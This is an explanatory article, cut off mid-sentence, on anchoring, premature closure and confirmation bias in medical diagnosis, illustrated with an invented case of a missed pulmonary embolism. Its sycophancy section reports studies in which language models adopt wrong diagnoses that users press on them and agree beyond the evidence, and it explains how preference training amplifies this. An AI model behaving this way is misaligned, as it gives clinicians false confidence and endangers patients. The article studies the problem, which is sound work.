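# Anchoring and premature closure in medical diagnosis, and what they show about sycophantic AI models

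## What are anchoring, premature closure and sycophancy?

Anchoring and premature closure are terms from the study of diagnostic error. A clinician who anchors gives early information too much weight and adjusts too little when later evidence arrives. A clinician who closes prematurely accepts a diagnosis before checking it adequately and stops considering others. Sycophancy, a term from the study of artificial intelligence, is a model's tendency to agree with what its user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence supports. The two fields of research developed separately, but both are relevant when a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis asks a language model (a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from large amounts of text to write replies) whether the diagnosis is right.

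### How a clinician reaches a diagnosis

The 2020 review *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes studies from the 1970s in which psychologists watched doctors and students think aloud while interviewing people playing patients. The doctors formed one or a few hypotheses near the start, then gathered information to confirm or refute them. The students worked the same way, but the doctors' hypotheses were better. Forming a hypothesis early is therefore not in itself a mistake.

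The clinician then works in a loop, which the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes. The clinician takes a history, examines the patient, orders tests, perhaps consults a colleague, and revises a working diagnosis after each round. Usually this is a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the patient's findings, ranked by likelihood. The list shrinks as results come in. When only one or two conditions remain, the clinician should check whether the likeliest one explains all the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's risk factors, and whether a single diagnosis is enough. The clinician needs only to reduce uncertainty enough to choose the next step well.

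Clinicians have to stop assessing a patient at some point, and nothing outside their own judgment reliably shows them when. According to *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* (2023), the assessment ends when clinicians feel they have enough information to identify the diagnosis. They can feel this before they actually have enough.

### A breathless patient

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman with known heart failure arrives at an emergency department short of breath. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid backs up into the lungs, which has already brought her in twice this year. The ambulance crew reports heart failure, the triage nurse writes it down, and the doctor gives her a drug to clear the fluid and admits her to a ward. She actually has a pulmonary embolism, a clot that formed in a leg vein, broke loose and lodged in an artery of the lung,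 and she needs different treatment quickly. The National Academies list pulmonary embolism among the diagnoses that can do serious harm if clinicians do not recognise and treat them early. The clues were swelling in one calf and a chest X-ray that showed clear lungs where the doctor should have expected fluid.

Several different things could have gone wrong here, and the vocabulary of diagnostic error is an attempt to tell them apart.

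Anchoring means giving new evidence too little weight against a first estimate. Suppose the doctor starts at 90 per cent for heart failure and 10 per cent for a clot, which is fair given her history, and suppose for simplicity that exactly one of the two is the cause. Say that a single swollen calf is six times as likely with a clot as with heart failure, and that clear lungs on the X-ray are three times as likely. If the two findings are independent of each other once the cause is given, the odds of heart failure against a clot go from 9:1 to 9:6 after the calf and to 9:18 after the X-ray, which puts the probability of a clot at 67 per cent. A doctor who has seen both findings and still puts heart failure at 80 per cent has anchored, because the estimate moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough.

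Premature closure means ending the search for a diagnosis too early. In this version, the doctor accepts heart failure, starts treatment and never orders the scan of the lung arteries that would have shown the clot. Perhaps nobody looks at her legs either. The doctor's mistake is failing to collect evidence, rather than misjudging it.

Confirmation bias means seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour the hypothesis already held. The doctor asks whether she has missed any tablets, eaten salty food or slept propped up on pillows, and orders a blood test for a hormone that a strained heart releases. The high result seems to support long-standing heart failure, but a large clot can also raise the hormone level, so the test does little to distinguish them. Etchells (2015), in *Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications*, describes a real patient whose doctors attributed his foot pain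 to nerve damage for two months while an artery in his leg was closing. Asking whether his other foot hurt too would have helped more than asking about tingling in the painful one, because nerve damage of this kind usually affects both feet, while either condition can cause tingling.

Diagnostic momentum is the growing acceptance of a diagnosis as it passes between people and records without new evidence. By evening the woman's chart contains four entries that mention heart failure, and a ward doctor could easily take them for four separate opinions, though all of them come from one guess in the ambulance. Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, describes how this happened to a 44-year-old man with masses in his brain. His doctors discharged him with a provisional diagnosis of vasculitis, an inflammation of blood vessels. Over the following months, clinicians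 stopped recording the diagnosis as provisional and stopped thinking of it that way. They scanned him throughout, and the scans kept getting worse, but it was only four months after his first admission that a second biopsy showed a brain cancer. Newman-Toker finds both anchoring and premature closure in this case, but it also gives a reason to distinguish them, because it shows that a team can keep testing and still fail to revise its diagnosis.

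### From a wheel of fortune to the bedside

The word "anchoring" had a narrower meaning before clinicians borrowed it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in groups that started from 10 and 45 in groups that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect. The starting number can also come from a person's own partial calculation. High school students with five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while others who saw the same product written from 1 upwards gave 512. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first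 few terms and then adjusted upwards by too little, since the correct answer is 40,320.

Clinicians use the term "anchoring" more loosely. Etchells describes a broad tendency to stick with a first impression, and counts the classical effect, insufficient adjustment of probabilities, as only one contributor. He also lists confirmation bias and the framing of the case, for instance a referral that reads "return visit for peripheral neuropathy" instead of "unexplained foot pain".

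The other difference, which matters more for the evidence, is that a doctor's starting point is usually informative. A number from a wheel carries no information about African countries, so any pull towards it is a mistake, whereas a history of heart failure helps explain why a woman is breathless and should influence her doctor to some extent. We can call the doctor anchored only if we know how far the later findings should have moved the estimate, and the likelihoods needed to work that out are less readily available in real cases than in invented ones. Reviewers also usually know how the case turned out, and Newman-Toker warns that this hindsight distorts their judgment of what the doctor could have known.

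### Is premature closure a bias or a result?

Reference works disagree about how premature closure relates to anchoring. The *Cognitive Errors Taxonomy* (2023) from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, lists premature closure first among its biases, alongside anchoring and confirmation bias. *Selected Biases*, a University of Pittsburgh teaching sheet, uses the term for a family of biases that includes anchoring and diagnostic momentum.

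Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, reject both arrangements. They gave medical students written cases, some of which contained a conspicuous finding that pointed to the wrong disease. When that finding came at the start, the students spent less time per word on the case and got more diagnoses wrong. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that the misleading information causes the errors, and that closure follows from the confidence it produces. They concede that confirmation bias could produce the same reading times.

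Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, goes further and calls premature closure "a convenient label". He argues that a student who does not know the design of the experiment sees the misleading finding as one more fact about the patient, and that a rational student should revise the probabilities accordingly. This explains the drop in accuracy better than it explains the effect of timing because, as he accepts, a purely Bayesian calculation would give the same answer wherever in the case the finding appeared. It seems safest to use "premature closure" to describe what the clinician did (accepted the diagnosis and stopped looking) and to leave its cause open.

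Many explanations of these errors start from dual-process theory, which holds that reasoning combines fast, intuitive recognition with slower, deliberate analysis. A doctor uses the fast kind when she sees a bull's-eye rash and thinks of Lyme disease, and the slow kind when she works through a list of conditions and checks whether the patient has the findings each one predicts. On this account, a doctor recognizes "heart failure" at a glance, and the error survives because she never checks it by deliberate analysis. Psychologists still disagree about whether the two kinds run side by side or the slow one is used only sometimes, and some researchers think missing knowledge explains diagnostic errors better than either kind of reasoning does.

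### Sycophancy

Suppose the doctor now gives the findings to a language model and adds, "This looks like her heart failure again. Do you agree?" The model answers that heart failure is the most likely cause, but it would have ranked a clot first if the doctor had given it only the findings. The findings are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the doctor's opinion.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. If the patient really did have heart failure, "yes" would be the right answer, and so would not be sycophantic. Shifting towards the doctor's view can also be appropriate, because the doctor has seen the patient and the model has not, so the doctor's opinion may carry some information that the typed findings lack. The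 model goes beyond the evidence when it shows social deference, which means accepting a claim because of who makes it, or to avoid disagreement.

Sycophancy still occurs when AI models make diagnoses. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had simulated patients insist on a wrong diagnosis without adding any clinical information. Nine models adopted the wrong diagnosis in an average of 23.2 per cent of conversations. A model may respond differently to a doctor, though.

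Training is part of the reason models are sycophantic. Developers show people pairs of replies and ask which is better, fit a second model (a preference model) that predicts their choices, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, those replies will tend to score higher. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 such pairs in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. People's choices also favoured truthful replies. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed that if replies that agree with a mistaken user score higher on average than replies that correct the user, even light training on those scores makes the model more sycophantic.

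More recent work suggests that human preference is a weaker cause of sycophancy than it once seemed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three large sets of human choices between replies. People chose the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points in two of the sets and by 1.5 in the third. This preference was often strongest where the user was right. They also found pressure toward sycophancy in the scoring instructions that developers give to automated judges, and in personal details about the user that a model receives with the question.

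Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that sycophancy can arise even when agreement earns no reward. In their economic model, a company wants its product to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers. A doctor who would look up "pulmonary embolism" but accept "heart failure" without checking is treating answers this way.

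### The argument to be tested

A second reader is a person or tool that judges a case someone else has already judged, to catch errors. Doctors have begun to use language models this way. In interviews reported in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), trainee general practitioners in Germany typically worked out their own diagnosis first and then used a model to check it. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one of them said. The argument for worrying about this practice has four steps, each of which could be false.

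1. Clinicians often settle on a diagnosis early and stop looking. The experiments and case reviews that bear on this come under *What is the evidence that doctors settle on a diagnosis too early?*
2. A second reader helps by bringing a separate judgment. *When is a second opinion worth having?* deals with how separate it has to be.
3. An agreeable model's judgment is not separate, because the clinician's diagnosis has helped to shape it. The evidence is in *Why do language models accept a diagnosis suggested to them?*
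4. The model's agreement therefore adds confidence without adding evidence. *Does an agreeable model make a clinician's error worse?* turns to what happens when clinicians use such models.

The third step depends partly on how the doctor asks. *Who Does What?* (2026), a survey of the roles people give to language models, notes that a second opinion can come from a model that has seen the first reader's view or from one that has not. A doctor who types in the findings without mentioning heart failure removes the most direct way for the model to echo the diagnosis, though wording such as "another flare-up" may still give it away.

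*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) formalizes the reasoning behind the fourth step. It models a perfectly rational person who holds a hypothesis and asks an AI for data. If the AI draws its examples from the world, the person's beliefs approach the truth. If it draws examples that fit the hypothesis, and the person takes them for a fair sample, the person grows more confident with every reply but gets no closer to the truth. This happens even though the person reasons correctly, because they are wrong about where the data came from. Real people may fare worse, since Tversky and Kahneman noted that inputs that repeat one another raise confidence even as they make predictions less accurate.

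The weak point of the argument is that its fourth step works only if doctors underestimate how readily the model agrees with them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models a rational user who knows roughly how much the AI favours its users' views and allows for that. Only agreement beyond the expected amount then counts as evidence for the user's view. A doctor who expected the model to say "heart failure" whatever the patient had would have no reason to feel surer on hearing it.

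## What is the evidence that doctors settle on a diagnosis too early?

### How common and how harmful diagnostic error is

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 795,000 people in the United States die or become permanently disabled each year because clinicians miss a dangerous disease or recognise it late. This was the first national estimate of such harm across all care settings.

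Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated the number of people seriously harmed from the roughly 13.7 million serious vascular events, infections and cancers that Americans develop in a year. Drawing on clinical studies, they calculated that clinicians miss or delay the diagnosis in 11.1 per cent of these cases, and that 4.4 per cent of all the cases, or about 600,000, end in serious harm as a result. These three groups of disease cause 75.8 per cent of the serious harm in studies of diagnostic error, so dividing by 0.758 gives the total for all diseases. The plausible range for that total is 598,000 to 1,023,000. Venous thromboembolism, which includes the clot in the breathless woman's lung, is one of the five diseases that do the most harm when clinicians miss them.

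Newman-Toker (2025), in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, raised the figure to about 909,000 using more recent visit numbers. He also checked it against the roughly 3.3 million Americans who die each year. If diagnostic error plays a part in 5 to 20 per cent of those deaths, which he thinks very likely, that amounts to between 164,000 and 656,000 deaths. Adding a similar number of disabilities puts his estimate well within the resulting range.

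The number of errors is much less certain than the number of serious harms, because researchers agree more on what counts as a death than on what counts as an error. Under the National Academies' definition, clinicians make a diagnostic error if they do not reach an explanation that is both accurate and timely, or if they reach one but do not tell the patient. The number of errors a study finds depends on how it interprets "timely". According to Newman-Toker, studies that count even short delays in diagnosing cancer can find errors in more than half of patients, while studies that count only long delays can find them in fewer than one in ten.

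Studies of hospital patients usually have two clinicians read each record separately and judge whether the doctors missed an opportunity to make the right diagnosis. Dalal, Plombon and colleagues, in *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, did this for 675 of 9,147 general medicine patients at a Boston hospital. They oversampled patients who had died or gone to intensive care, then weighted the results to represent all the patients. They estimated that 7.2 per cent of patients suffered a harmful diagnostic error and 1.1 per cent a severely harmful one. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, found errors in 52 of 347 patients (15 per cent) at five Swiss hospitals. The errors harmed 43 patients, or 12 per cent of the total, compared with 7.2 per cent in Boston. Marx and colleagues think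 their broader definition may explain part of the difference, since they counted missed opportunities even when nobody ever reached a final diagnosis.

Reviewers often disagree about individual cases. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Before discussion, the Boston reviewers scored 0.52 and the Swiss reviewers 0.43. The two Swiss reviewers independently saw an error in only 18 of the same patients. They disagreed or were unsure about many more, and after discussion they classified 32 of those cases as errors. Most of the errors in the final count were therefore cases that at least one reviewer had not initially judged to be errors.

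The choice of patients matters at least as much. Axios' *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024) reported that reviewers found diagnostic errors in 23 per cent of a sample of nearly 2,500 patients who had died or gone to intensive care at 29 American teaching hospitals. One of the researchers, Jeffrey Schnipper, cautioned in a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital that this is not the overall frequency of errors in hospitals. In *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) worked without reviewers. They searched the records of Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, for patients whom an emergency department had sent home shortly before an emergency admission. They estimated that 3.2 per cent of 302,837 emergency admissions followed a potential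 error within the previous nine days.

All of these methods probably miss errors. A chart contains what the doctor noticed and thought worth writing down, so a doctor who never looked at the breathless woman's legs would not record a swollen calf. Newman-Toker cites two emergency department studies from the same pair of hospitals. When researchers followed patients forward and telephoned them afterwards, they found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events and 27 times as many deaths from misdiagnosis as when they reviewed charts.

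### What reviewers find when they look for causes

Doctors may make a diagnostic error because they settle too early, but also because they lack a test, misread a scan or have never heard of the disease. A high error rate doesn't show which of these happened, so reviewers also record what went wrong in each case, and they usually find several problems.

Marx and colleagues found an average of 6.7 contributing factors per error. The most common was a failure or delay in considering the correct diagnosis, which occurred in 40 of the 52 patients. In 31, the doctors did not order a necessary test or ordered it late, and in 26 they gave too much weight to another diagnosis. This pattern is consistent with premature closure but does not establish it, as one case shows. The patient had a history of extensive clots in the deep veins and took a blood thinner, which the doctors paused before a bowel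 procedure. Three days later the patient felt a sharp pain on breathing in, then became increasingly breathless and feverish. The doctors suspected pneumonia, and when a chest X-ray did not show it, they decided to keep watching. Later that day the patient fainted, and a scan found clots in both lungs. The reviewers recorded that the doctors had given too much weight to a coexisting diagnosis and had been late in considering the right one. But the doctors do not seem to have been convinced of pneumonia, so they may have gone wrong less by settling on an answer than by failing to think of a clot.

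The best-known evidence on premature closure itself is an older study, *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005). It collected 100 cases in which specialists in internal medicine had made a diagnostic error. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis made in life, hospitals' quality assurance work, and voluntary reports by doctors. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 of those patients died. The researchers read the records and, where they could, interviewed the clinicians.

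Graber and colleagues sorted the causes into three groups. In seven cases they found only "no-fault" causes, such as a disease that shows itself in an unusual way. In the other 93 they identified 548 factors, or 5.9 per case. Faults in the system, such as poor procedures, teamwork or communication, contributed to 65 of those 93 cases, and faults in the clinician's thinking contributed to 74, so 46 involved both. Most of the faults in thinking arose when clinicians put information together rather than when they gathered it. The most common cause was premature closure, which they define as a failure to go on considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

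Chu and colleagues reached a similar ranking of causes when they reviewed cases that trainees presented at one hospital's emergency medicine conferences on deaths and complications. More than half of the cases involved a diagnostic error, and the reviewers blamed faulty synthesis of information more often than missing knowledge, according to AHRQ PSNet's *How common are cognitive errors in cases presented at emergency medicine resident* (2018).

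Graber and colleagues studied cases that somebody had already noticed and reported, so their percentages don't describe diagnostic errors in general. Their definition of premature closure also fits most wrong diagnoses almost automatically, because a doctor who is treating the wrong disease has usually stopped considering the right one, whatever the reason. A reviewer who knows how the case ended will also find it easy to name an alternative that the doctor should have kept in mind.

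Missing knowledge is harder for an observer to detect. Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) had unusually good evidence of it in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*. They gave 88 students in Munich eight computer cases of breathlessness, tracked which screens each student opened, and asked for a written explanation of every diagnosis. The students got 304 of 704 diagnoses wrong. Braun and colleagues attributed 24 per cent of the errors to inadequate skills, such as misreading an X-ray, 16 per cent to inadequate knowledge, and only 10 per cent to premature closure. One student saw that a stain had revealed bacteria in the patient's blood, could not remember which species the stain identifies, and diagnosed "infection" when the answer was tuberculosis. Without the written explanation, a reviewer might well have concluded that the student had settled for a vague diagnosis too soon.

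Braun and colleagues suggest that reviewers in the 2005 study may have mistaken gaps in knowledge for premature closure because the records did not reveal those gaps. Practising internists surely know more than students, so the students' figure probably does not hold for doctors. But the ranking of causes clearly depends on how much of the doctor's reasoning the reviewer can see.

### Adding a distracting finding to a case

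An experiment avoids some of these difficulties, because the researcher knows the right diagnosis in advance and decides what information will mislead. Sílvia Mamede and colleagues developed the method of salient distracting findings, in which the researcher takes a written case with a confirmed diagnosis and adds a striking detail that people strongly associate with a different disease. Some participants read the case with the detail and others without it. If the first group makes more errors, and especially if it names the disease associated with the detail, the detail is the likely cause.

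Al Essa and colleagues used this method in the experiment central to the debate about premature closure and bias. One of their cases is a 45-year-old lawyer with pain in the upper abdomen. He drinks heavily and has an irregular liver surface, slightly swollen ankles, and small spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. As a distraction, the history also mentions an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier with no recent follow-up. The researchers counted a diagnosis of "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error caused by this distraction.

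Fifty-eight fourth-year students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 different cases. Each student saw four without the distracting finding, four with it at the beginning and four with it at the end. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on successive screens, and a computer recorded how long the student spent on each. Two experts gave each diagnosis 1 point if it was right, half a point if partly right and 0 if wrong.

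| | No distracting finding | Finding at the beginning | Finding at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Share of diagnoses that were errors matching the distraction | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Reading time, seconds per word | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The students were less accurate when they saw the distracting finding, whether it came early or late, and they made more than twice as many errors of the kind it suggested. The difference in accuracy between an early and a late finding was not statistically significant.

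Al Essa and colleagues used reading times to test two accounts of how misleading information causes diagnostic errors. It might make students weigh competing hypotheses, which should slow their reading, or it might lead them to accept the first hypothesis and pay less attention to the rest, which should speed it up. When the misleading finding came early, students read about 11 per cent faster. Earlier researchers had inferred premature closure from indirect signs such as incomplete lists of the patient's problems, and Al Essa and colleagues believe they are the first to have measured it directly.

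The reduction is small, about eight seconds on a 150-word case. Because the students worked through the same three screens in every version, the experiment shows that they put less effort into evidence they already had. It could not show whether they would also fail to look for more evidence, as a doctor does by never ordering a scan.

The evidence that only an early finding has this effect is also weaker than it first appears. Reading time fell significantly with an early distracting finding and not with a late one, but the average for a late finding was halfway between the averages for an early finding and for none. A late finding cannot change how quickly someone has already read the beginning of a case, so any effect should appear on the last screen. There the students spent 0.54 seconds per word without a distracting finding, 0.48 with an early one and 0.45 with a late one. These differences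 were not statistically significant, so they do not establish that a late finding speeds up reading, but they also do not support the idea that it has no effect.

Confirmation bias could also make a student skim, and it is not the only limit Al Essa and colleagues name. The instructions asked students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and added that "the first impression is often correct", which more or less encouraged them to settle on a diagnosis early. The participants were also students, whose average accuracy was only 0.27 even without a distracting finding, so most of their errors had a cause other than the distraction. Al Essa and colleagues suspect that people who know the diseases well are harder to mislead.

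In earlier experiments, the same cases also misled residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. Al Essa and colleagues report that the pattern of accuracy and distraction errors was similar. To decide how many students to recruit, they assumed a difference in accuracy of about 0.15, which was typical of previous studies and close to the 0.16 they later found for an early distraction. So it is reasonably well established that a misleading detail makes doctors in training less accurate too, but so far only one group of students has been found to read the rest of the case faster as well.

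### Interns with a simulated patient

Written cases leave out the noise and pressure of a ward. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017) recreated some of this in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*. They reviewed 70 sessions in which 25 interns, doctors in their first year after medical school, treated a computerised mannequin at a hospital in South Australia while actors played the rest of the team. In one scenario, a patient became breathless from heart failure after knee surgery. This reverses the breathless woman's case, since recent surgery is a natural reason to suspect a clot.

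The patient and the nurse asked the interns questions such as "what are you thinking?" to bring out their reasoning, and at the end a senior doctor asked for their assessment. Two critical care specialists then watched the recordings and checked each session for a list of cognitive errors, counting an error only when both agreed it was present. They found premature closure in 78.6 per cent of sessions and anchoring in 75.7 per cent. The rates did not change significantly over the year of training.

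Yet the interns reached the correct diagnosis in 85 per cent of sessions, typically within about four minutes, so they must have been right in most of the sessions with premature closure. The rating form helps to explain this. For one of its two items on premature closure, raters judged whether the intern had failed to consider a thorough differential diagnosis. An intern who recognised low blood sugar at once and treated it could easily be marked down for that without having harmed anyone. For the other, they judged whether the intern had tended to fix on a salient feature early, which is closer to anchoring and can still lead to the right diagnosis.

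Interns took longer to reach a diagnosis in sessions with anchoring, and those who showed confirmation bias tended to be right less often, though the second result was only borderline statistically significant. But raters found premature closure in nearly four out of five sessions, most of them successful, so finding it in a large share of errors does not show that it caused them. Showing that would require knowing how much less often it occurs when the diagnosis is right, which Graber and colleagues could not measure because all 100 of their cases were errors.

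## Do cognitive biases or gaps in knowledge cause the errors?

Suppose the breathless woman's doctor had both clues, the swollen calf and the clear X-ray, and still treated her for heart failure. Perhaps the doctor knew what the clues meant but didn't stop to think about them because her history of heart failure was so suggestive. Or perhaps the doctor didn't know how strongly clear lungs count against heart failure. Researchers disagree about which explanation fits most diagnostic errors. The answer matters for designing a second reader, because a doctor who knows the relevant fact needs a reason to stop and think, while one who doesn't needs to be told it.

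### The case for bias

Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician at Dalhousie University in Canada, is the best-known advocate of the view that biases cause most of these errors. Croskerry (2009) describes analytic diagnosis as a logically sound process of testing hypotheses, and Croskerry and Nimmo (2011) call it "generally more reliable" than intuition, which they consider sometimes useful but prone to error. On this view, doctors should learn which situations tend to mislead them, monitor their own thinking, and switch to analysis when they notice warning signs. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* (Corrao and Argano, 2022) calls for medical schools to teach students "how to think and not what to think", but also for doctors to fill the gaps in their knowledge.

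The best evidence that cognitive biases cause errors comes from experiments in which researchers change something that should not affect the diagnosis. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) brings together five such experiments on 265 Dutch residents. Two of them used written cases in which the patient was either neutral or disruptive (for instance, aggressive, distrustful or contemptuous). When the patient was disruptive, average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.64 to 0.54 among family medicine residents and from 0.51 to 0.41 among internal medicine residents. Each resident diagnosed patients of both kinds, so differences in knowledge between residents can't explain the drop. The drop is also hard to see as a sensible response to new information, because a patient's contempt for doctors is poor evidence about what disease the patient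 has.

Two other experiments tested availability bias, the tendency to judge something likely because examples of it come easily to mind. In one, residents assessed the quality of a Wikipedia entry about a disease such as Q fever, then diagnosed patients who seemed to have that disease but had something else. Their accuracy was 0.56 on these cases, compared with 0.70 on cases that did not resemble the disease.

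The other experiment, which Mamede and colleagues published in 2010, also tested whether reflection could correct the errors. Residents judged how likely a suggested diagnosis was in a few cases, then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which looked like an earlier case but had a different cause. HealthDay, a medical news service, reported that second-year residents averaged 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alike cases and 2.19 on the others. When they reconsidered the look-alike cases using a structured procedure, their average rose to 2.03, closing three quarters of the gap. According to Health Imaging's *JAMA* report, the researchers took this as further evidence of flaws in reasoning rather than in knowledge.

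The results for first-year residents complicate this interpretation. These residents scored higher on the look-alike cases (2.03) than on the others (1.42), so the earlier cases do not seem to have misled them, yet reflection raised their score on the look-alikes to 2.31. Some of the second-year residents' improvement may therefore have come from attempting the case a second time rather than from correcting a bias. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, a review of teaching methods, also cites an experiment by Li and colleagues on dengue fever in which reflection did not reliably correct errors caused by availability bias.

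The procedure also fits both theories. The residents had to list the findings that supported their diagnosis, those that contradicted it, and those they would have expected but did not see. They then had to consider alternative diagnoses in the same way. This is slow, deliberate reasoning, but it also makes doctors recall what they know about each disease, so it cannot help much if they know little.

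### Does slower thinking prevent errors?

Geoffrey Norman, Sandra Monteiro and their colleagues think that fast and slow reasoning both produce errors, and that most errors come from knowledge that is missing or poorly organised. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and Wyer (2024) argue that the difference between fast and slow thinking is better understood as a difference in the knowledge a doctor retrieves. A patient who resembles one from last winter brings that earlier diagnosis to mind immediately. Working out which findings distinguish two diseases takes longer because the doctor has to recall and compare facts about both.

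In 2012, Sherbino and colleagues found that residents spent less time on the cases they diagnosed correctly. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fast thinking caused most errors and slow thinking corrected them. But it is weak evidence, because difficult cases both take longer and produce more errors.

A better test is to tell doctors how quickly to work. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues told some second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools to be careful, thorough and reflective, and others to answer as quickly as possible. The careful group spent 30 per cent longer on each case but was no more accurate. Severe time pressure did make novices less accurate in a 2016 experiment by ALQahtani and colleagues, but the researchers kept telling them that they were falling behind, which may have made them anxious as well as hurried.

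Fast judgments can also be surprisingly accurate. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites studies in which radiologists detected abnormalities with about 70 per cent accuracy after seeing an image for a fifth of a second. It also describes an experiment in which doctors diagnosed a skin condition more accurately if they had just seen a similar case. The same process causes availability bias when the earlier case suggests the wrong diagnosis. A doctor who stopped relying on such memories would avoid some errors and make others.

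Defenders of the bias theory can reasonably reply to the trial of careful and quick residents that taking longer is not the same as checking well. In a commentary on the dispute, *Deciding about fast and slow decisions*, Croskerry, Petrie and colleagues call analysis only "typically" slow. Dhaliwal (2024), in *'This time is different'*, notes that a doctor thinking analytically may look for contradictory evidence, but may also enjoy the evidence that fits or ponder irrelevant details. The trial therefore counts heavily against advising doctors simply to slow down, but less heavily against advising them to look for evidence that they are wrong. Because it used written cases that supplied the clinical findings, the trial also could not show whether hurried doctors gather less evidence.

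Some evidence suggests that doctors sense when they have made a mistake but cannot correct it. In 2015 Monteiro and colleagues let residents choose which cases to review after diagnosing them quickly. The residents were more likely to return to cases they had got wrong, but they changed their diagnosis in only 8 per cent of those. The knowledge theory predicts this if the residents lacked the facts they needed, but they could equally have gone back only to reassure themselves.

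### What changes when a reviewer knows the outcome

Many advocates of the bias theory rely on reviews of real errors, such as the one in which Graber and colleagues named premature closure as the most common fault. The reviewers knew the diagnosis was wrong before they judged the reasoning behind it.

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder*, tested how much that knowledge matters. They asked 37 doctors, all members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, to read eight accounts of how a clinician had worked up a patient and to pick out the biases they saw from a list. Zwaan and colleagues chose ambiguous cases and kept the clinician's reasoning the same but varied the ending, so that the outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half of the accounts and a wrong one in the other half.

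The doctors reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They agreed on which biases were present hardly more often than chance, with Cohen's kappa for the individual biases ranging from 0.000 to 0.044. The Boston and Swiss reviewers, who had to decide only whether an error had occurred, agreed much more closely.

This makes it hard to tell from case reviews how often biases cause errors. A reviewer who finds three biases in a case that ended badly might have found one or two in the same reasoning if the patient had recovered. Halving the counts would not fix this, because reviewers who disagree about which biases are present cannot reliably rank the biases. A published response to the editorial *Premature closure* (2016) calls the underlying mistake the "hypothesis of special cause", the assumption that wrong diagnoses must come from a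 different kind of thinking than right ones. The interns with the simulated patient are a counterexample, because they closed early in most sessions and were usually right.

In this study, Zwaan and colleagues chose cases that were not clear examples of any bias, so experts might agree more about a flagrant one. The result also does not directly favour the knowledge theory, because a reviewer who learns that a doctor missed a clot could exaggerate the doctor's ignorance as easily as the doctor's bias. The experiment did not test this. A fairer review would also include patients whose doctors made no error. Zwaan and colleagues did such a review in 2012, and Norman reads it as evidence that most errors came from inadequate knowledge.

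### Knowing how similar diseases differ

Sílvia Mamede has contributed to both sides of this debate. She co-wrote *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013), on strategies for overcoming bias. Her later experiments test whether doctors can resist a misleading cue if they know a disease's discriminating features, the findings that distinguish it from similar-looking diseases.

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, tried to teach these features to 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. Each resident spent two hours on either diseases that cause jaundice or diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. For every case, the resident listed findings for and against each plausible diagnosis, picked out the findings that best distinguished the diagnoses, and then compared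 the result with a table that experts had filled in.

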